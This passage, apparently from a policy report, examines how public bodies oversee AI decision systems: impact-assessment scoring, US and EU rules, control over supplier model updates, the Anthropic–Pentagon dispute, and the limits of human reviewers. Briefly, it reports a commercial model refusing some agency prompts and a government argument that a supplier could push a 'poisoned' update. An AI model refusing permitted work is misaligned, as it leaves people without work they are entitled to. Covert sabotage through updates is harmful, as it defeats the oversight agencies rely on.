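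The office should write the conditions for withdrawing the system before launch, when nobody has a reputation tied to it. It might decide to suspend the flag if the false-flag rate passes 6%, or if any group's rate is more than double the average. The system with the 23% rate would never have started under the second condition. M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, and to stop using it if they can't reduce the risks properly.

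These conditions do little good unless the office funds the measurements. Investigating flagged claims shows which flags were false, but the missed frauds are among the 941,500 unflagged claims, which nobody has a reason to open. Only 1,000 of those are fraudulent, so a random sample of 10,000 would find about 11 frauds. At an hour per claim, checking that sample would take about six officials a full year, and managers will be tempted to cut this work first.

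### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that produces a numerical score. Federal departments complete it when they start designing a system and again before the system goes live, and they must publish the second version. The duty also covers systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department can't avoid it by having an official sign each decision.

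Under the current rules, 65 questions measure risk. They cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, the impact on people and the data, and the answers add up to a raw score of at most 169. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision, and are worth up to 77 points. The raw score is reduced by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), and is not reduced otherwise.

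The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level, and the table lists the main ones from its 2023 version. A deputy head is the top civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Who may make the final decision | Staff training | Special approval |
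|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Machine | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Machine | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | Human only | Documentation and courses | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Human only | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

From Level II upward, qualified experts must also review the system, and people must be told that a machine is involved. Level II requires at least one expert, and Level IV requires at least two. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

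Take a system with a raw score of 98, which is 58% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, its score falls to

98 × 0.85 = 83.3, or 49.3% of 169.

The system is now at Level II. Under the 2023 requirements, it no longer needs the deputy head's approval, and a machine may make the final decision. With 61 mitigation points, the department would still have needed the deputy head's approval and a person to make the final decision.

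The discount rewards departments for taking precautions, and it can lower a system from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between 51% and about 59%. But the precautions that qualify a system for the discount may have little to do with the safeguards that the discount removes. Good privacy protection and thorough consultation are valuable, but neither provides a person who can notice that the system has misread a claimant's case.

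### What the score can hide

In Canada, a department fills in the assessment form for its own project. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that similar tools from Dubai and Ghana also rely on self-assessment. The Government of Canada's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records that people the government consulted asked for stronger oversight and better assessments.

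The score also determines whether a system must undergo expert review, which is compulsory only at Levels II to IV, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A department that wrongly places its system at Level I therefore avoids the reviewer who might have caught the error. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that reviewers should examine the form as well as the system, and that departments should record complaints and when staff overrule the system. Both ideas are sensible, but the first helps only if a review takes place.

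Ignorance can also lower the score. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should pick the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a precaution it can't confirm. But it is lenient for risk questions, where a department that knows little about the source of its data may look safer than one that has investigated and found problems.

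Setting the weights involves a value choice, as setting a fraud threshold does. The questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the impact on people, and the type of decision is worth only 8. A system with the worst possible answers on both impact and decision type would score 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, which is Level II. It would need at least 27 more points from the other areas to reach Level III. A real system that dangerous would probably score them, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

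The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a machine-learning system that sorts and prioritises Employment Insurance work. It scored 30 on an older version of the form, which placed it at Level I, a low level, with no expert review and no notice to claimants. One safeguard is that officers will recalculate a claim if the client inquires about the file, but a client who has received no notice may not know there is anything to inquire about.

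Publishing the answers partly makes up for self-scoring, because outsiders can dispute them. It helps less when the department withholds what the answers describe. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), gave one of its systems a raw score of 52 and Level II, and noted that the rules might stay secret "to safeguard the integrity of the immigration system". Some secrecy is reasonable there, as it is for the signs of benefit fraud, but without the rules readers cannot judge whether 52 was a fair score.

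### The American and European rules

M-25-21 doesn't use a score to classify AI. It treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effects, whether or not a person oversees the decision. It presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, including deciding who gets federal benefits and detecting fraud against government services. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, for instance by arguing that the flag is only one consideration among many. The benefits office couldn't honestly argue this while its officials refused every flagged claim.

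High-impact systems need testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. People must also be able to get a human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026, a year after memorandum M-25-21, to put these safeguards in place. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls M-25-21 and its Biden-era predecessor "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into procedures an agency can follow.

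The memorandum has several loopholes. It doesn't count software as AI if people wrote all its rules, so it wouldn't cover a hand-written points system for spotting fraud, though Canada's directive would. It also exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" from the minimum safeguards, although agencies must still apply them where practicable. If the benefits office ran a pilot on 50,000 claims, a twentieth of its yearly total, it would falsely flag 2,475 people.

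An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. These requirements do constrain the officer, but M-25-21 also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and someone with that job can easily see a safeguard that delays a launch as an impediment.

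Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most "high-risk" AI systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. These include systems that evaluate whether people qualify for public benefits. The body must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how those affected can complain. It then sends the results to a regulator.

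An American agency keeps more of the process internal. It must publish its waivers, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to publish the assessment or send it to an outside regulator, and the memorandum expressly creates no rights for the public. Under Article 27, an outside body can examine the assessment, and no office can waive its own. But Article 27 doesn't require a comparison with the existing process, an independent reviewer or a signature from whoever accepts the risk. It also leaves most of the technical testing to the company that supplies the system, whereas M-25-21 requires the agency to test it. A benefits office that wanted a good assessment would combine the two approaches by running the tests M-25-21 requires and sending the results to an outside regulator, as in Europe.

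The European duty does not apply yet. Amendments that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main reason was that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports. The Commission's proposal had not changed the substance of the high-risk duties, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. Late standards are a fair reason to give manufacturers more time, but a weaker reason to let a public office wait before writing down whom its system might hurt, since it can do that without a technical standard.

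### A dossier that outsiders can use

Caputo proposes giving the assessment legal force. American agencies must already keep a record of the evidence and reasons behind a decision, and courts review the decision against that record. He would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record whenever an agency adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would have nine parts, and its length would depend on the stakes. In the benefits office, each part would let an outsider check something specific.

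| Part of the dossier | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Identity, scope and role in decisions | Whether officials ever reject a flag |
| Origin of the data | Whether past investigations concentrated on one group |
| Performance | The 5% false-flag rate, and the 23% hidden inside it |
| Stress tests | Whether a trivial change to a claim removes the flag |
| Monitoring plan | Which error rate triggers a review, and how the office would notice it |
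| Explanations available | Whether anyone can reconstruct why the system flagged a claim |
| Change log | Which version was running on the day of the flag |
| Governance | Who owns the system and who can authorise changes |
| Supplier's terms | What the supplier keeps secret, and the reason given |

The first part is the most unusual, because Caputo wants agencies to document both whether human reviewers have discretion and whether they use it. In an office where officials sign every refusal, that entry would read "58,500 flags, no disagreements", and a claimant's lawyer could show it to a judge. Litigants could challenge a decision by pointing to a gap in the dossier, such as a missing test or a known fault that the agency ignored. In return, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met the audit standards and an independent check had confirmed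 that it had.

The independent check matters because the agency would write the dossier itself, just as a Canadian department fills in its own form. Caputo acknowledges that auditors inside an agency may share its blind spots, and he also wants outside government auditors.

The obvious objection is that the dossier adds paperwork to a government that Caputo already considers clogged with procedure. He replies that one evaluation can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the work it covers. He says the proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the models, because the dossier would then be one more layer of procedure. In the benefits office, which handles a million claims a year, a €500,000 dossier would add 50 cents to the cost of each claim. If the supplier replaced the model every month and each version needed an equally thorough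 evaluation, the added cost would be €6 per claim.

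## Keeping control of suppliers and model updates

If a supplier replaced the fraud model every month, the benefits office would have to spend a lot on evaluation. Each new version could also flag different people. The supplier would then be deciding who gets flagged, though no law gave it that power, and the office might not know that it had lost some control over the decision.

### How a supplier comes to hold public authority

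Secret criteria are the simplest way for a supplier to end up making policy decisions. If the supplier treats its method as a trade secret, the office can't tell whether the software counts irregular earnings as a sign of fraud, so the supplier in effect makes that decision.

A supplier's usage terms, its rules on what customers may do with its product, can also limit a public body. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The model refused some prompts, so limits meant for the general public restricted the agency's work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing suggested malice or negligence.

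Updates can be hard to spot when an office uses a model over the internet, because the supplier can change the version on its own servers while the product's name, price and screens stay the same.

An office that dislikes a supplier's secrecy, terms or updates will probably put up with them if no other software can read its case files. Caputo warns that suppliers may design their products to make switching expensive, and may resist audits that would reveal a system's limits.

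A government office that uses a supplier's AI still has to answer for the results. Sill (2026) argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that agencies need enforceable accountability for their suppliers' AI as well as their own. A claimant has no contract with the supplier and can't vote it out, so she depends on the terms the office negotiated.

### Terms to agree before signing

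The office has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should insist then on terms that let its own auditors and outside ones test the system and read its documentation without asking the supplier each time.

The supplier should also give up any right to withhold evidence from a court as a trade secret. Suppliers reasonably fear that competitors will read what they disclose, so Caputo would use a protective order, which lets the judge and, where appropriate, the challenger's experts see the material but not publish it. He thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights.

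The office needs advance notice of updates and a fixed version, meaning that the supplier keeps running the version the office tested until the office approves another. The US Defense Department already has something close to this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the copies of Claude on the department's systems are static, and that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut them down. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. However, old versions accumulate security faults, and the supplier has to maintain them. A reasonable contract might guarantee each version for a year and allow urgent security repairs, which the office would test immediately afterwards.

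The office must also be able to export its data and logs in a format that other software can read. To reopen a past refusal, it has to know which version of the model scored the claim, what information that version used and what score it gave. If the office loses those logs when the contract ends, nobody can reconstruct the decision.

Finally, the office should test a replacement before it needs one. Once a year, it could run a month's claims through another model, or through simple written rules, and record how long the switch took and how the results differed. The US Department of Health and Human Services was late in preparing for a switch, telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" on 2 March 2026, three days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

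### What the American purchasing rules leave out

M-25-22, the companion to M-25-21, covers buying AI. It directed agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for use across the government, then drafted a standard clause based on M-25-22.

The first draft, in March 2026, covered data use, performance standards and change management, and it would have overridden the supplier's own commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). But a contractor can't always comply with such a clause. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the maker of the underlying model complied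 with every provision, even though its only agreement with the maker is a standard online one that it can't negotiate. If the maker doesn't announce its updates, the company can't warn the department about them.

GSA revised the clause in June 2026, when it was still a proposal. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties and caps what a supplier may owe when the government decommissions a system. The draft applies to government data in large language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A fraud model that only produces a score would therefore presumably fall outside it, although its errors could do far more harm than those of a tool that drafts letters.

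M-25-22 also has gaps. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* reports that the memorandum distinguishes AI customised for government from AI embedded in products with substantial other uses. Its requirements may therefore not apply to an AI feature in an ordinary spreadsheet, even if a caseworker starts using it to rank claims. The memorandum also doesn't cover national security systems. Because it regulates agreements between agencies and suppliers, it doesn't require an agency to consult the public when an update changes how the agency treats them.

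### When an update changes the rule

An American agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it can amend a rule. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", under which a model update that changes how a rule is applied in practice would have to go through the same process as an amendment to the rule.

Suppose an update raises the invented office's false-flag rate from 5% to 7%. The system now flags 69,300 honest people a year instead of 49,500, even though parliament hasn't changed the law and the minister hasn't changed the threshold. If the system catches the same number of frauds, the share of flags that are correct falls from 15.4% to 11.5%. Checking every flag takes about 47 full-time officials instead of 35.

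The supplier may believe this update is an improvement. If it also raised the share of frauds caught from 90% to 95%, the office would catch 500 more a year, but it would flag about 40 more honest people for each extra fraud caught. As with the fraud threshold, the minister rather than the supplier should decide whether to accept that trade-off.

Caputo would judge whether an update is material by whether the supplier has changed the model's basic structure, and by how the update affects outcomes, the reasons behind them and particular groups. A change in reasons matters even when overall outcomes stay the same. If a model that assesses disability claims switches from relying on work history to relying on medical evidence, claimants need to send different documents.

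For a material change, the agency would update the system's dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. The full amendment process would apply only if the update changed the standard the agency used in practice. In the benefits office, this depends on what officials do with a flag. If they only check the claim, the extra 19,800 people face delay and inconvenience, and notice is probably enough. If they refuse every flagged claim, the model's flags determine who is refused, so the update changes the standard and would need the full amendment process.

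Caputo accepts that requiring the full process for every small adjustment would freeze the technology, so he wants agencies to set thresholds in advance. But small updates can add up to a material change without any of them crossing the threshold. If the office treats a rise of one percentage point as material, five updates of 0.4 points each would take the figure from 5% to 7% without triggering the process. The office should therefore compare each new version with the last one that went through the process, not with the previous month's.

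There is also a legal objection based on *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that courts can't demand more public consultation than the Administrative Procedure Act requires. Caputo answers that an update amends the rule in practice if it changes the standard being applied, so the Act's existing process should apply. A court could still disagree, because the text of the rule would not have changed.

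The trigger works only if the office knows that something has changed. As a simple safeguard, the office can keep 10,000 past claims that investigators have confirmed as honest and run every new version on them. The old version would flag about 500 and the new one about 700. Chance would rarely move the first figure by more than about 40, so the office could be confident that the change was real. With only 200 claims, the figures would be about 10 and 14, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

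### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A national dispute over usage terms arose in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that select and attack targets on their own. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

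In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it.

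The department relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results differ. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no hearing beforehand. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. By then the department had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin noted that the record didn't show why the department's own tests would fail to catch one. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

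On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the department under the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that building restrictions into Claude through training counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions. They also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, whereas Lin had found retaliation.

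Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could otherwise apply the label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review adds that a supplier's ability to send out ordinary software updates might now count as a risk. The government could then exclude a supplier over a danger that it could often control by staying on a fixed version.

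The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work, but it doesn't ban Claude across the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

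### Who may limit a state's use of a model

The courts were deciding whether the government's penalties were lawful, which doesn't settle who should set the limits. The case for the elected government is that voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also argues that a military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the department's lead negotiator, said that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

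The case for the company starts from its freedom to decide what to sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude wasn't reliable enough for them, and the limit on surveillance on the grounds that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic has since argued that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

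Reliability is partly a factual question, and the department can test it. The argument about surveillance is harder to settle because the two sides can interpret Congress's silence differently. The government can say that elected officials may do whatever Congress hasn't forbidden. The company can reply that Congress never considered surveillance on this scale, so its silence isn't consent. A supplier's refusal is a fragile safeguard because the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. A statute would bind the department whichever supplier it used, and voters could hold legislators responsible for it.

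Civilian agencies face a milder version of the same question. GSA's March draft would have given them a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", but the June draft dropped that term. A benefits office can avoid most of the problem by listing the uses it needs in the contract and barring the supplier from adding restrictions before the contract ends, though the supplier can still refuse to sign.

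### Building or buying

An office that builds its own system avoids some of these negotiations, but often fewer than it expects. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that British civil servants built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations, and that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Officials there describe their arrangements with suppliers as "collaborations" rather than procurement. Whatever these arrangements are called, a government that builds a tool on someone else's model still needs notice of changes to that model.

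Building a fraud model in-house costs more per claim in a small office than in a large one. Suppose that building and maintaining the model takes six specialists at €100,000 a year each. That adds 60 cents per claim in an office that handles a million claims a year, but €30 per claim in one that handles 20,000. An office that buys a model still needs staff to test updates and manage the contract. If that takes two of the six specialists, buying is cheaper only when the licence costs less than €400,000 a year.

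Caputo thinks the case for public development is strongest where the stakes for rights and welfare are highest. On that view, the invented office should build its own fraud model, because the model learns from the office's claims and can stop payments that people live on. It could buy the language model that drafts its letters, since training one would cost far more and a poor draft is easier to correct than a wrongly stopped payment. The bribery allegations at Albania's AKSHI suggest that public developers need the same audits as private ones. Smaller offices could share a public team, but a faulty update would then affect claimants in all of them at once.

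## Giving officials real power to overrule the system

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers supervised the algorithm and had the authority to change its classifications. But they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from their superiors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, describes the case.

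A benefits office could build its own fraud model, lock its version and audit it every year, and its officials might still not control the decisions. They have control only if they can spot a wrong output, have the means to change it and can do so without damaging their careers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) would have the office presume that the system is deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, even if a person takes the final step.

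### Two ways to follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when it is wrong. For example, a caseworker might refuse a claim because the system flagged it, even though she has payslips that explain the claimant's income. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the output only when it suits one's prejudices. A caseworker who distrusts single parents might uphold every flag on a single parent but look for innocent explanations when the system flags anyone else.

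Automation bias and selectively following the system need different remedies. Training officials to doubt the system may reduce automation bias, but an official who follows it selectively already doubts it, just in the wrong cases. Counting her disagreements with the system won't reveal the problem either, because she disagrees with it quite often.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the EU's AI Act mentions. Under Article 14, suppliers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time an EU law has explicitly named a cognitive bias. They also think the Act gives the duty to raise awareness to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The office that uses a system must assign competent people to oversee it, but the supplier must make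 them aware of automation bias. The bias can also come from how the office organises and motivates its staff, including how little time it gives caseworkers, and a supplier's on-screen warning can't change that.

### What people did with advice in experiments

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they chose well. About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the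 rest saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either much. Even when the grades most strongly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The peer-reviewed version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, therefore describes the result as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

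Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants slightly preferred women. The discriminatory model reduced that preference, and among male participants it produced a bias against women. It also made participants less likely to choose Italians. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared, but German participants were as biased against Italians as they had been without AI.

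Participants would have made better lending decisions by always following the AI. Those advised by the discriminatory model got back about 110 points on average, and would have got back about 120 if they had followed all its advice. With the fair model, the figures were 107 and 115. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it, so an office can't find out how much its staff defer to a system by asking them.

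The participants were private-sector professionals doing an unfamiliar task for small sums, so the 55% is a poor guide to how often a caseworker would follow a fraud flag. The follow-up interviews may be more relevant to caseworkers, although only 13 volunteers took part. These volunteers generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A caseworker whose ministry wants to pay out less might well put the ministry's interests first too.

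Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online experiment with 292 participants, who were not a sample of public officials. Participants made predictions with a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation, while others could adjust it. Participants preferred the algorithm two-thirds of the time, and being able to adjust its advice raised that preference by 7 percentage points. But it also made decisions less accurate, because participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. This may be because the algorithm did worst on the hardest predictions, where people had no better idea. Sele and Chugunova add that the result probably depends on the setting, including how expert the person monitoring the algorithm is and whether she can see the information behind the recommendation.

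In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc examined automation bias and selective adherence in public-sector decisions. The same year, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen reported that street-level bureaucrats trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. This is milder than selective adherence, since professional judgement isn't the same as prejudice and is often right. But a caseworker who trusts the system only when it agrees with her gains little from it and may become more certain of her mistakes.

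### Officials who overrule well, and officials who don't

Judges are the best-studied officials with the power to overrule a system. Many American judges see a computed risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant or how long a sentence to impose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence in *Man and Machine* and find little sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those in the group without the tool. They may have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway, so the 70% doesn't prove that they deferred to the tool. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentences declined over the years, whereas growing dependence would have increased it.

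Some judges do better than the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who often overrode a tool's recommendations. Those who outperformed it were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. The sample is small, but it suggests that overruling a system improves decisions when the official has relevant information the system lacks, and makes them worse when she gives weight to an irrelevant detail.

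The evidence is more encouraging for child welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that found an algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases taken up, and that screeners narrowed it to 9%. Another study found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But after a reform in Kentucky gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores, they overrode it to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

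Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models that were similarly accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, then randomly varied which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chances, so the officers shielded applicants from an arbitrary difference between the models. Nobody can know whether the officers also chose the right applicants, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

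Automation bias is still real. EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were. One difference may be that a radiologist reads the same image as the AI, while a judge also has the case file and the defendant in front of her. A benefits reviewer could be in either position, depending on whether she has time to examine more than the system's flag.

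### Does a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study were more willing to use an algorithm they could correct, but they corrected it badly. Ben Green, whom the EDPS cites on the power to override, argues that rules requiring human oversight can similarly legitimise flawed systems. Such rules reassure people that somebody will catch the errors, so an agency can adopt a system it might otherwise have had to reject, even if the reviewer can't catch them.

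The EDPS also warns that organisations may skimp on testing because they expect their staff to notice any defects, and that flawed algorithms often make subtle errors that even well-trained people miss. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper check, partly because management set targets for the number of notices and cared less about whether they were right.

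If Green is right, an office shouldn't count its reviewers as a safeguard until it has evidence that they catch errors. This is a demanding standard, but the office already applies it to software when it requires a supplier to show that a fraud model works before awarding the contract.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that review comes too late even if the reviewers are good. By the time they see an output, somebody has already decided what the system should optimise, which data it uses and how it trades one aim against another. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible results while leaving those earlier choices alone. He imagines a city platform that sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The patrols record further incidents, so the platform sends still more police, and each deployment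 looks reasonable to the official who reviews it.

The benefits office has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a reviewer who clears one wrong flag doesn't change the data or the threshold. Before the system starts, Santoro would set rules for what it may optimise, which data it may use, when a person must step in, and when the office must review it or shut it down.

Santoro's argument is strongest for systems that set their own intermediate goals and act continuously without approval for each case. A fraud flag that needs a reviewer's signature is different, because the reviewer can still keep a claimant from losing that week's rent money. Her decisions can also lead to a better design. If most of the flags she clears involve irregular earnings, the office has a reason to retrain the model or raise the threshold. Santoro is right that she can't make those changes herself, so the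 log of her decisions has to go to someone who can.

Corrêa and colleagues say that keeping humans involved is a normative and political choice, which a society might make even if machines became able to do the overseeing. This doesn't answer Green well, though, because a reviewer with no time or authority doesn't give claimants the human judgement the society chose.

### Thirteen reviewers or four

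EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The system must let reviewers intervene, and reviewers need the information to evaluate its decisions, real authority to override it, and intentions that fit the job, such as wanting decisions to be fair rather than to meet a quota. EDPS adds decent working conditions and enough time for review, and it expects organisations, not just individual reviewers, to put all of this in place.

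Time is the easiest of these to measure. Fully investigating a flagged claim takes about an hour, but a reviewer might need only 20 minutes to read the file and decide whether the flag looks right. At that rate, reviewing the invented office's 58,500 flags takes 19,500 hours a year. If each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for files after leave, training and meetings, the office needs 13 reviewers.

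With only four reviewers, the office has 6,000 hours, or about six minutes per file. That may be enough to read the claim form and the flag, but probably not to compare a year of payslips with the claimant's bank statements. The reviewer would have little more information than the system, like the radiologist with the mammogram. If a reviewer costs €60,000 a year, the nine extra reviewers add 54 cents to the cost of each claim.

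Even with thirteen reviewers, the office can still refuse many honest claimants. Suppose the reviewers clear 60% of the wrong flags and uphold every right one. They save 29,700 honest claimants from refusal, but if the office refuses every claim whose flag they uphold, it refuses the other 19,800 honest claims along with the 9,000 fraudulent ones. More than two-thirds of its refusals are then wrong, even though the reviewers have overturned 51% of all flags, which would look like vigorous oversight in an annual report. For even half of the refusals to be right, the reviewers would have to clear about 82% of the wrong flags.

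An upheld flag should do no more than open an investigation. If each investigation takes an hour, the 28,800 upheld flags would require about 19 more officials.

The minister can also give reviewers more time by raising the fraud threshold. The higher setting flags 1% of honest claims and produces 16,900 flags a year in total, which gives four reviewers about 21 minutes for each, but it misses more frauds. This supports Santoro's point about early choices, because the minister sets the threshold before the first file arrives, and it limits how carefully anyone can review a file.

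### Making it possible to disagree

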